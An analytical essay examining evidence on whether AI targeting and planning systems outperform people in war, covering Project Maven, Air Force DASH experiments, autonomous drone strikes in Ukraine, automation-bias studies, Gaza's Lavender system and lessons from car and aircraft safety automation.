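The US Army has tested recognition software in exercises for years. In the summer of 2020, a program scanned satellite images at a base in North Carolina and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). After soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps checked the choice and agreed, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the corps developed the Maven system through exercises that progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. The software also passed soldiers' strike requests up the chain of command for approval.

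According to figures made public in 2024, human analysts in tests with the corps identified objects correctly about 84 per cent of the time, and Maven about 60 per cent. Maven had been trained largely on images of deserts, and its success rate fell in other terrain.

A single accuracy percentage doesn't distinguish attacks on the wrong targets from missed targets. Software could score 60 per cent by missing 40 of 100 tanks or by mistaking 40 of 100 buses for tanks, but only the second error would get the bus passengers killed.

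Maven could still help analysts, even though it scored lower than they did. If its misses were independent of theirs, only 6.4 per cent of objects would escape both (0.16 × 0.40), and a team that followed up everything either of them flagged would find about 94 per cent. If the same camouflage defeats both, the team may find no more than the analysts' 84 per cent. Either way, the team would also have to sort through two sets of false alarms.

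Comparing scores from different tests can mislead. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into combat trials, the project's first algorithm was about 80 per cent accurate on drone video of people, vehicles and buildings. The later score of 60 per cent doesn't necessarily mean Maven got worse, because the images and objects were different. For the same reason, that score is a poor guide to how software performs in 2026.

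*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* recounts a more worrying failure, which Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in December 2021. An experimental program had been trained to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor pointed at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it data from a different sensor, pointed almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence.

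The misplaced confidence would be more dangerous than the low accuracy. In the first section's example, with 150 people on an airliner and 50 at risk from a missile, a weapon should fire only if the contact is more than 75 per cent likely to be a missile. A system that reports 90 per cent will fire. If the true chance is 25 per cent, firing leads to about 113 expected deaths and holding fire to about 13. An equally inaccurate system whose reported confidence matched its accuracy would have held fire.

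Simpson blamed the training data and thought the Air Force should continue the work. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, calls such software "brittle", meaning that it fails outside the narrow conditions it learned from. Makers of driverless cars can deal with this by collecting more pictures of pedestrians from more angles, but Chinese and Russian missile launchers are much harder to photograph. Developers therefore generate artificial images from the real ones they have. These may well fix the software's trouble with an unfamiliar angle once someone has noticed it. In a war, though, the enemy can influence what the software sees next, and will look for whatever the artificial images left out.

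### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), on how well software could help staff plan operations. It compared the software's plans with plans people made unaided. The Air Force said that in the first experiment, software made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

For DASH-2, held that summer, seven teams of developers had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software was about as accurate as people and answered in under ten seconds. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the work, was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software produced ten plans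 in about eight seconds, while staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but some of the software's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of software choosing an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy weather.

Errors like this are hard to catch when software produces many solutions at once. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. In one case 70 per cent of an algorithm's recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of every 300 solutions would be invalid. Checking 300 solutions at a minute each would take a person five hours, so staff would look at a few and hope that the software had ranked them well.

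DASH-3 took place that September, with participants from the United States, Canada and Britain. According to the Air Force's account in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" 97 per cent of the time. People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

Picking the best of several tools somewhat overstates how well the machines perform. If seven tools each had a true success rate of 80 per cent and each produced 30 plans, the luckiest would typically score about 90 per cent. Luck would therefore add only about 10 points, which can't explain a gap of 49.

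The test conditions explain more of the AI tools' advantage. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said he had deliberately put people outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but they had to solve problems such as protecting a drifting Navy ship or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The Air Force also replaced the classified networks and data that staff normally use with unclassified stand-ins so that civilian companies could take part.

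The scenario was new to the software too, and both sides received about 20 pages of documents beforehand. People forgot or misremembered some of the material under pressure, while the best tools retained all of it. But the company behind the winning tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The 97 per cent therefore partly reflects careful human preparation, which a staff may not have time for in a real crisis. The experiment also did not fully simulate weather. Organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield, so the result is weak evidence that developers had fixed the kind of error the general described after DASH-2.

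DASH-3 is still good evidence that software can beat stressed people at keeping track of ranges, fuel and timing. That makes it more plausible that software would also do better at checking coordinates against a no-strike list, which the headquarters at Kunduz failed to do. But it provides little evidence about telling targets apart. In DASH-2, someone had identified the targets before the software chose weapons for them. For DASH-3, Ohlund listed risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes as factors, but not harm to civilians. Producing options is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of a battle decision, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

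### Killings by autonomous drones in Ukraine

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 2026) describes the earliest reported killings by such drones. Its source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a test near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew to a chosen area and attacked whatever they found there. They sent back no video, and nobody could recall them. Piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers and a destroyed truck.

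Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) qualifies the account with "if true". The account comes from a man who makes drones, and no video of the attacks is public. Even if fully accurate, it is weak evidence about telling targets apart, because the drones were supposed to attack everything in the area, including any farmer or Ukrainian patrol. It is also unclear how many of the ten drones hit anything, or how well human pilots would have done over the same ground.

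Ukraine did not adopt the method. Its rules in effect require a person to make the final decision to attack, and Kokhanovskyy says this applies even to the interceptors he is developing against Russia's Shahed attack drones.

The New York Times reported on 24 August 2026 that a Russian drone operating without human guidance had killed three civilians. The drone exploded beside a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

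Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the evidence that Ukrainian officials and investigators gave the newspaper. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap one-way attack aircraft, flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. In the wreckage, investigators found cameras and a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for an operator's commands. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so they could read its terrain images and its code, which showed what kinds of object the software had been trained to attack. They believe an operator chose the petrol station and the software then searched there for something to hit, such as a propane tank.

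Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna alone does not prove a drone chose its own target, since it could also have followed a preprogrammed route. The evidence for autonomous targeting therefore comes mostly from the code, which Ukrainian experts examined. Reporters photographed Nvidia computers in two other Russian drones, but Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, considers the attack the first documented case of its kind, if the findings hold up.

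If they do, the recognition software may not have been at fault. The drone failed to get round a building next to the petrol station and exploded against its wall, so it could have identified the propane tanks correctly and still killed the same three people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, observes that the operators chose a category of target rather than a victim.

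A pilot with a video link might have steered round the building, or seen the people and turned away. But a pilot ordered to blow up the propane might have hit it and killed more people. So we can't tell from the attack whether a human pilot would have caused fewer deaths. It is evidence, though, that states now use such weapons in cities before anyone has shown that they are safe there.

### What developers say about their own systems

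DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a man from the company says the guns have no automatic firing option because of concerns about friendly fire. He says DevDroid could enable it, but first needs more feedback from ground forces to understand when it would be safe. This caution is informative because companies that sell military technology usually have a reason to exaggerate what it can do.

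The BBC also asks how such a gun would recognise a soldier who wants to surrender. This problem is becoming common. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* quotes a captured Russian who saw only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered. A person watching through the drone's camera may spare a soldier who raises his hands. Without that person, the software has to recognise the gesture, and an enemy who learns which gesture works will sometimes fake it.

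Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, took a similar position in a dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company already supplied Claude for intelligence analysis and other military work. But it would not agree to unrestricted use. DW (2026) reported that Amodei considered AI systems not yet reliable enough to power deadly weapons without a person in ultimate control, and that military officials had threatened to use a Cold War-era law to force the company to comply.

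Amodei called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracies and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He also said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making its systems more reliable.

His statement deserves some weight because Anthropic knows its models well and was resisting a powerful customer. But the company also benefits from a reputation for caution, and he gave a judgment about reliability rather than a measured error rate. His statement also concerned only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of early 2026. Much narrower systems, such as a program trained only to spot propane tanks or a naval gun that tracks fast objects by radar, could be more reliable at their one task.

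### Open sky, open sea and close combat

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his own mistake to argue that autonomous weapons may work in open sky and at sea but not in close combat on land. In August 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his eyesight.

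Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he doesn't want it to make the decision. He argues that sensors can easily pick out a target at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. In a ruined street, though, a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window may be hanging up laundry or aiming a rifle. Soldiers read such scenes from context and behaviour, while software compares pixels with learned patterns. He doubts that more data or computing power will close this gap.

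His own order doesn't show that people are better at telling targets apart. Every report he received supported the same conclusion, and a machine given the same reports would probably have made the same mistake. Knowing exactly where the other Rangers were might have prevented it, and a position beacon can supply that information without understanding the scene.

Ramos's larger argument is partly about what happens inside the machine, but *outperform*, as defined earlier, concerns how many people die. Software doesn't need to understand childhood to kill fewer children than soldiers do. It does need information that separates a child playing from a child planting a bomb, and the image often lacks it. A soldier may know that a nearby school has just closed for the day. Someone could give a machine that fact too, but would first have to realise that it mattered. Ramos's examples are therefore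 good reasons to doubt machines in close combat for now, but they don't show that machines will always do worse than soldiers.

He may be too optimistic about identifying targets in the air. An aircraft in an empty sky is easy to find and follow, but its pilot's intentions are still hard to judge. The Vincennes tracked Flight 655 on radar for seven minutes before shooting it down, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down friendly jets after misclassifying one of them as a missile. Machines have the clearest advantage where motion alone is enough to identify an object, since no airliner, for example, flies at 900 metres per second just above the waves.

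At sea, too, a warship far from land has a distinctive size and shape and gives off military radar signals, all of which can help a machine identify it. But in a crowded strait, an attacker's speedboat may look just like a fishing boat until it turns towards a ship.

A robot could still have an advantage in close combat because it doesn't need to protect itself and so is free to hold fire. Arkin (2020) points out in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* that a commander can even sacrifice a robot to protect civilians or friendly troops.

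The firing rule from the first section shows how much this could matter. Suppose a soldier sees a figure at a window. Firing may kill one innocent person, and holding fire may kill one soldier. If a gunman at that window would be sure to hit, firing leads to fewer expected deaths among soldiers and innocent people once the figure is more than 50 per cent likely to be a gunman. If a robot is alone in the street instead, holding fire puts nobody at risk, so even 95 per cent suspicion does not justify a shot. The robot can wait until the figure fires at it, and then it no longer has to guess what the figure intends.

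This advantage disappears when the robot is escorting soldiers or guarding residents, because a gunman could kill them while it waits. Waiting doesn't help much with a roadside bomb either, since the bomb may kill whoever drives past an hour later. A one-way drone like the Molniya can wait only until its power runs out, and then it must crash somewhere even if it has found no clear target. A remotely controlled robot can wait just as long as an autonomous one, so a rule requiring human approval need not give up this advantage.

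In the table below, "shown" means a measured comparison or a good record has favoured the machine. "Plausible" means there is good reason to expect the machine to do better, and "unsupported" means the evidence above provides no such reason. Someone could still build a machine that does better at a task marked "unsupported".

| Task | Setting | Machine better than people? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
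| Tracking an aircraft's height and speed | Air defence at sea | Shown, in one well-recorded case | Aegis measured Flight 655 correctly while several of the crew believed it was descending |
| Choosing weapons and routes for a known target | Unfamiliar planning problems under time pressure | Shown for speed; shown for quality only in DASH-3 | The best tool's plans passed 97 per cent of the time and people's 48 per cent, after much preparation of the data |
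| Checking a target against a no-strike list | Any planned strike | Plausible | Software can compare coordinates instantly, but the list has to be right |
| Telling a fast, low missile from an airliner | Open sea | Plausible | They move very differently |
| Telling a warship from a merchant ship | Open sea | Plausible | Size, shape and radar signals differ |
| Recognising military vehicles | Satellite images of familiar terrain | Unsupported | Analysts scored 84 per cent and Maven 60, though the figures are old |
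| Recognising weapons | New angles, sensors or terrain | Unsupported | One program was right 25 per cent of the time and 90 per cent confident |
| Telling an attacking aircraft from a harmless one | Busy airspace | Unsupported | Height, speed and radio replies may not reveal intent |
| Holding fire until a target's status is clear | Close combat with no one else at risk | Plausible | The robot can be sacrificed, but so can a remotely controlled one |
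| Telling a fighter from an armed civilian | Close combat | Unsupported | The same rifle or posture can have several explanations |
| Recognising surrender | Front line with drones | Unsupported | Gestures vary and an enemy can fake them |
| Estimating how many civilians an attack will kill | Planned strike on a building | Plausible | Investigators can check forecasts against later counts |
| Weighing those deaths against military gain | Any attack | Unsupported | Experienced officers disagree, and there is no answer key |

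## What happens when a person must approve a machine's decision

The argument that requiring human approval leads to more deaths depends heavily on its third premise. That premise is that when a machine makes mistakes less often than people do, adding a human decision leads to more deaths than letting the machine act alone.

Approval can fail in two ways. The person may approve nearly every attack, which results in a low *c* (the share of the machine's wrongful attacks that the person stops). Or the person may overrule the machine when it is right, which results in a high *d* (the share of its correct attacks that the person prevents).

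Even a crew that approves every attack the machine proposes can miss some correct ones because approving them takes time. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* puts the lag between seeing a problem and acting on it at about half a second, even for someone paying full attention. A missile flying at 900 metres per second covers 450 metres in that time.

People tend to use quick, automatic reasoning when they deal with computers, according to *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an essay on the ICRC's blog. This leads them to play down doubt and overlook missing evidence. The essay warns that people who review a machine's decisions are also affected, and that they deliberate less as the machine gets faster. This is a good reason to expect a low *c*, but measuring it takes experiments.

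### Experiments that compare people, machines and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and a machine did a task, separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, the machine gave its answer and a person made the final decision. This is close to approval, except that participants could often correct the machine when it had missed something, which a person who only approves attacks can't do.

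People and machines together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores spread), which researchers conventionally call small. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the better of two measured scores is sometimes higher only by luck. But people and machines together did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, so a military that now uses unaided people could expect to gain from giving them a machine's advice.

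Tasks at which the machine was better than people are a better test of the third premise than the overall average, which includes many tasks at which people were better and nobody has much reason to remove them. Where the machine was stronger, people and machines together scored 0.54 standard deviations below the machine alone, which is good evidence for the premise. Where people were stronger, the two together scored 0.46 standard deviations above people alone. Results varied enormously between experiments, though, so neither figure predicts what would happen on a particular ship.

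One of the pooled studies used the same design for several tasks, with a machine that was right 73 per cent of the time.

| Share of correct answers | Machine alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine, and the scores fit this. In 1,000 hotel reviews, the machine alone would get 730 right, and people and the machine together would get 690. People must therefore have spoiled at least 40 of the machine's 730 right answers, a *d* of at least 5 per cent. With 1,000 birds, the machine alone would also get 730 right, but the two together would get 900. People must therefore have corrected at least 170 of the machine's 270 mistakes, a *c* of at least 63 per cent.

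Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more deaths. Suppose people corrected 68 of the machine's mistakes about hotel reviews, a quarter of the total. To end up with 690 right answers, they must also have changed 108 right answers to wrong ones. If each correction had stopped a wrongful attack and each new mistake had let a real threat through, human approval would still have saved lives as long as a wrongful attack killed more than 1.6 times as many people as a missed threat. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about medicine and bail decisions, where a less accurate combination of person and machine may be worth using if people prevent rare but very harmful errors.

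Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the analysis to look only at generative AI, such as systems that write text. Across 171 comparisons, people and AI together did on average 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The margins of error for this average and the earlier one overlap, so the problem hasn't clearly grown, but it hasn't disappeared with better machines. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The search started partly from reviews of education, software engineering, medicine and creative work, so the update provides little evidence about telling targets apart.

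### Identifying aircraft with a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a task much closer to air defence. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. Each participant had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these ten rounds, either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

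People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20 per cent of the time after receiving the AI's advice. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people become overconfident in AI when they know a little about it and recognise its limits as they learn more.

Changing an answer is only a mistake if the advice is wrong, so these rates don't directly measure automation bias. The share of changes that improved the answer is more useful. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, only about half of the changes made on an algorithm's advice were improvements for those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most.

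Most participants were also poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, against 2.5 for guessing at random. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to follow an adviser, especially one described as well tested. Horowitz and Kahn defended recruiting members of the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military staff to do the identification differently.

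Their later work, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), casts doubt on that. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52 per cent. When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18.2 per cent for civilians, according to the researchers' statistical model.

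These figures allow a rough estimate of *c*, if the participants' first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice. When the AI was wrong, 77 per cent of the cadets' first answers would be right. In about 8 per cent of all these cases, the cadets would then switch from the right answer to the wrong one, leaving 69 per cent in which they caught the AI's mistake. The same calculation gives 34 per cent for the civilians. Of the 35-point gap, 25 points arise because the cadets were better at recognising aircraft, and only 10 because they were better at resisting bad advice. Both estimates are probably too high, because the practice rounds had no time limit.

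The experiment does not provide a comparable estimate of *d*. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds with an AI adviser, but this count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. As a real-world example of people rejecting a correct machine, they write that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the system on the Vincennes could not identify types of aircraft. The experiment also did not measure deaths from delay, which matter most when a missile is approaching.

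The results from civilians therefore probably understate how well a trained crew would catch a machine's mistakes, at least in a short test. Over months of service, a crew's *c* might be much lower. About half the advice in the experiment was wrong, whereas a crew might see a good system identify hundreds of aircraft correctly before its first mistake. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors of this kind when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

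There are other reasons not to assume that a real crew would do as well as the cadets. The cadets were volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. They were not tired or in danger, and no officer was telling them to trust the machine. Trained crews have also followed wrong identifications. Patriot batteries shot down friendly jets in 2003, killing three people, and Horowitz and Kahn partly blame a practice of relying on the system's automatic settings.

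The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told that testing had been extensive, and 4.6 per cent when told it was still going on. This was sensible given what they knew, but the "extensively tested" advice was no better than the rest because the researchers had set the accuracy at random. A crew that trusts a machine because of its test record depends on the quality of those tests.

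### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known report of people approving nearly everything comes from Gaza. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that he would spend about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the investigation put Lavender's error rate at 10 per cent. Those wrongly marked included people who had the same name as a Hamas member or had inherited a phone number.

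On this account, the check would have stopped few wrongful attacks even if it had taken much longer. Suppose Lavender marked 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 5 of those 100 were women. Spending 20 seconds checking each person's sex would take about five and a half hours and stop 5 of the 100 wrongful attacks, so *c* would be 5 per cent. Spending 20 minutes on each person would take 333 hours and stop the same five. To notice that a man had been marked wrongly because he had inherited a phone number, the reviewer would have to find out who was using the phone now.

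The Israeli military (IDF) disputed this account, telling the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who was one, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The IDF gave neither a review time nor an error rate in its response. Because it described its rules and the investigation's sources described what they did in practice, officers may have been required to examine targets properly and still have spent 20 seconds on each.

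Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that reviewers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post report, they attribute what happened to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept before a strike. But +972 Magazine repeated in a later article that intelligence officers had admitted to giving 20-second approvals even though they knew that Lavender misidentified people. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully verify any of this without access to the IDF's systems.

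If the investigation is right, Lavender is strong evidence that approval can fail to protect people, but not that requiring approval causes deaths. A weapon that attacked everyone on the list without approval would have killed the people the reviewers approved and also the few they rejected. The requirement could still do harm indirectly. Commanders might refuse to let a machine with a 10 per cent error rate attack people by itself, but accept the same list once someone has glanced at each name. The worthless check would then lead to attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

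### Training, independent information and selective review

The cadets' results seem to support training as a remedy, but Kahn and colleagues did not test it directly. West Point selects its students, so cadets may have been better at the task before their training. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but that doesn't rule out other differences. A stronger test would train a randomly chosen half of a group of crews, then show all of them the same machine errors. The survey of 9,000 people also gives reason for caution about short courses, because people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers most often.

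Giving the reviewer more information should help if the information is independent of the machine's mistake, but the machine's own explanation often isn't. If software mistakes a sickle for a rifle, its explanation may be that it detected a long metal object in someone's hands. In their first meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations or from showing the machine's confidence level. Their 2026 update found that AI improved people's performance more when it came with explanations, but they report no such link when comparing the person and AI together with whichever performed better alone.

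The evidence for independent checks is somewhat better. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti as finding that automation bias is best reduced by designs that make people question a machine's output and verify it for themselves. In the easier rounds of the aircraft experiment, participants could also check for themselves by comparing the picture with a guide. The reviewer of a planned strike might get a recent photograph from another source, or have to identify the building before seeing the machine's answer, but a crew with 14 seconds to stop a missile has little time for either.

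Selective review would save time by sending a person only the cases the machine is uncertain about. In the earlier example of 100 missiles and 900 harmless aircraft, the machine proposes 95 correct attacks and 9 wrongful ones, and a reviewer stops 40 per cent of the wrongful attacks and 4 per cent of the correct ones. Suppose the machine marks 20 of its 104 proposals as uncertain and carries out the rest without approval, and each harmless aircraft is an airliner with 150 people on board. The table shows the net number of lives saved compared with the machine alone.

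| | Wrongful attacks stopped | Correct attacks prevented | Lives saved if a missile kills 20 | Lives saved if a missile kills 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person reviews all 104 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 464 | −600 |
| Person reviews 20, of which 6 are wrongful | 2.4 | 0.56 | 349 | 192 |
| Person reviews 20, of which 1 is wrongful | 0.4 | 0.76 | 45 | −168 |

When each missile kills 300 people, reviewing every attack increases deaths, but reviewing only the uncertain attacks reduces deaths if they include most of the machine's mistakes. When each missile kills 20 people, reviewing every attack is still better. Selective review might also do better than the table shows, because a person with 20 cases instead of 104 can study each one for longer.

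In the last row, the machine's estimate of its own uncertainty is wrong. The Air Force program that was right 25 per cent of the time and reported 90 per cent confidence would have sent few of its mistakes to a reviewer. An enemy who found a way to make the software report high confidence in its mistakes could avoid human review altogether.

There is little experimental evidence that selective review works. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the first meta-analysis gave people and machines separate parts of a task in advance. These combinations did 0.22 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87. In the 2026 update, combinations with some division of labour also tended to do better, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this may reflect other features of those experiments. Dividing a task is also a broader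 idea than sending a person the uncertain cases.

A military could test selective review before relying on it. In an exercise with known targets, one group of crews could review every proposal and another only those to which the machine gave low confidence scores, while the organisers recorded each group's mistakes and how long it took. For planned strikes, the military could also have people check a random sample of the proposals with high scores. If they found many mistakes, the scores would be a poor guide to which attacks need review.

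## What driver assistance and other safety systems show

Critics of human control requirements often compare weapons with cars. They argue that if software that brakes or drives saves lives, requiring people to stay in charge causes avoidable deaths. The World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* suggests that self-targeting weapons might reduce needless killing in war as self-driving cars might reduce deaths on the road. Reason's *Let Slip the Robots of War* goes further, saying that driverless cars could cut the toll of traffic accidents by up to 90 per cent. It also quotes Anderson and Waxman's view that what matters morally is whether a machine consistently performs to a specified level.

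Cars now divide driving between person and machine in three ways, with very different results. Automatic emergency braking acts when the driver hasn't, a partly automated car drives while a person supervises, and a driverless taxi drives with nobody at the wheel.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect that a car is about to hit something, and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't. It does this without anyone's approval because there is no time to ask.

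The largest study comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with automatic braking ran into the back of another vehicle 49 per cent less often than cars without it. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reduction was 55 per cent.

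Researchers studying automatic braking rarely know how far each car has driven, so they compare crashes the system could prevent with crashes it could hardly affect, such as being hit from behind. In an invented example, suppose that cars with and without automatic braking were each hit from behind 1,000 times. The two groups then probably drove about the same amount. If the cars without it hit another vehicle 1,000 times and the cars with it only 510 times, automatic braking prevented about 490 crashes. Researchers can tell from the records which cars left the factory with the system, but not whether drivers had kept it switched on.

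People outside cars gain much less. Frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others on the road fell by 8.5 per cent. PARTS also found no significant drop in run-off-road crashes for cars that only warned drivers leaving their lane, while cars that could also steer back had 5 per cent fewer. This modestly supports the critics, since only the cars that could steer for the driver showed a benefit.

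In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, ordered carmakers to fit automatic braking to all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. Most new cars already have it, but the rule sets a higher standard. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and detect pedestrians in the dark (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year.

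On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed a two-year delay, citing tests in which current automatic brakes performed poorly at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). On the agency's earlier estimate, about 720 more people would die because of the delay, but only if carmakers could have met the standard on time, which they say they couldn't. Their trade association has sued to block the rule and argues that the rule would make cars drive erratically, as Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports. Land Line's *NHTSA* describes false alarms in trucks. Drivers complained that the shadow of a bridge had set off their brakes, and an investigation covered Freightliner trucks, some of which had stopped completely in a traffic lane with nothing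 in front of them.

Automatic braking stops something a person is doing, so its record is better evidence for giving machines a veto over attacks than for letting them start attacks.

### Automatic recovery and collision warnings in aircraft

Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighter jets with an equivalent of automatic emergency braking, called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

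The designers made the system wait until the last moment to intervene, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would have switched off anything that kept interfering. A conscious pilot can also override it. The Air Force therefore got the benefit of automation while leaving pilots in control during normal flight.

The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002 is stronger evidence for the critics, because a crew followed a person's instruction instead of a machine's correct one. A Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were heading for each other at the same height. Both carried a collision-avoidance system that exchanges radio signals with other aircraft to work out which should climb and which should descend. The systems instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. But a few seconds earlier, a controller in Zurich, working alone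 at two screens, had told the Russian crew to descend, and they followed him. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The Überlingen collision passes the counterfactual test because the warning systems were already on board, and the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other if both crews had followed them. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in January 2001 after a similar conflict between a controller and the automatic warning. After Überlingen, the United Nations' aviation agency made clear that pilots must follow the warning even when a controller contradicts it. They still fly the manoeuvre themselves, but they are no longer supposed to weigh the two instructions against each other.

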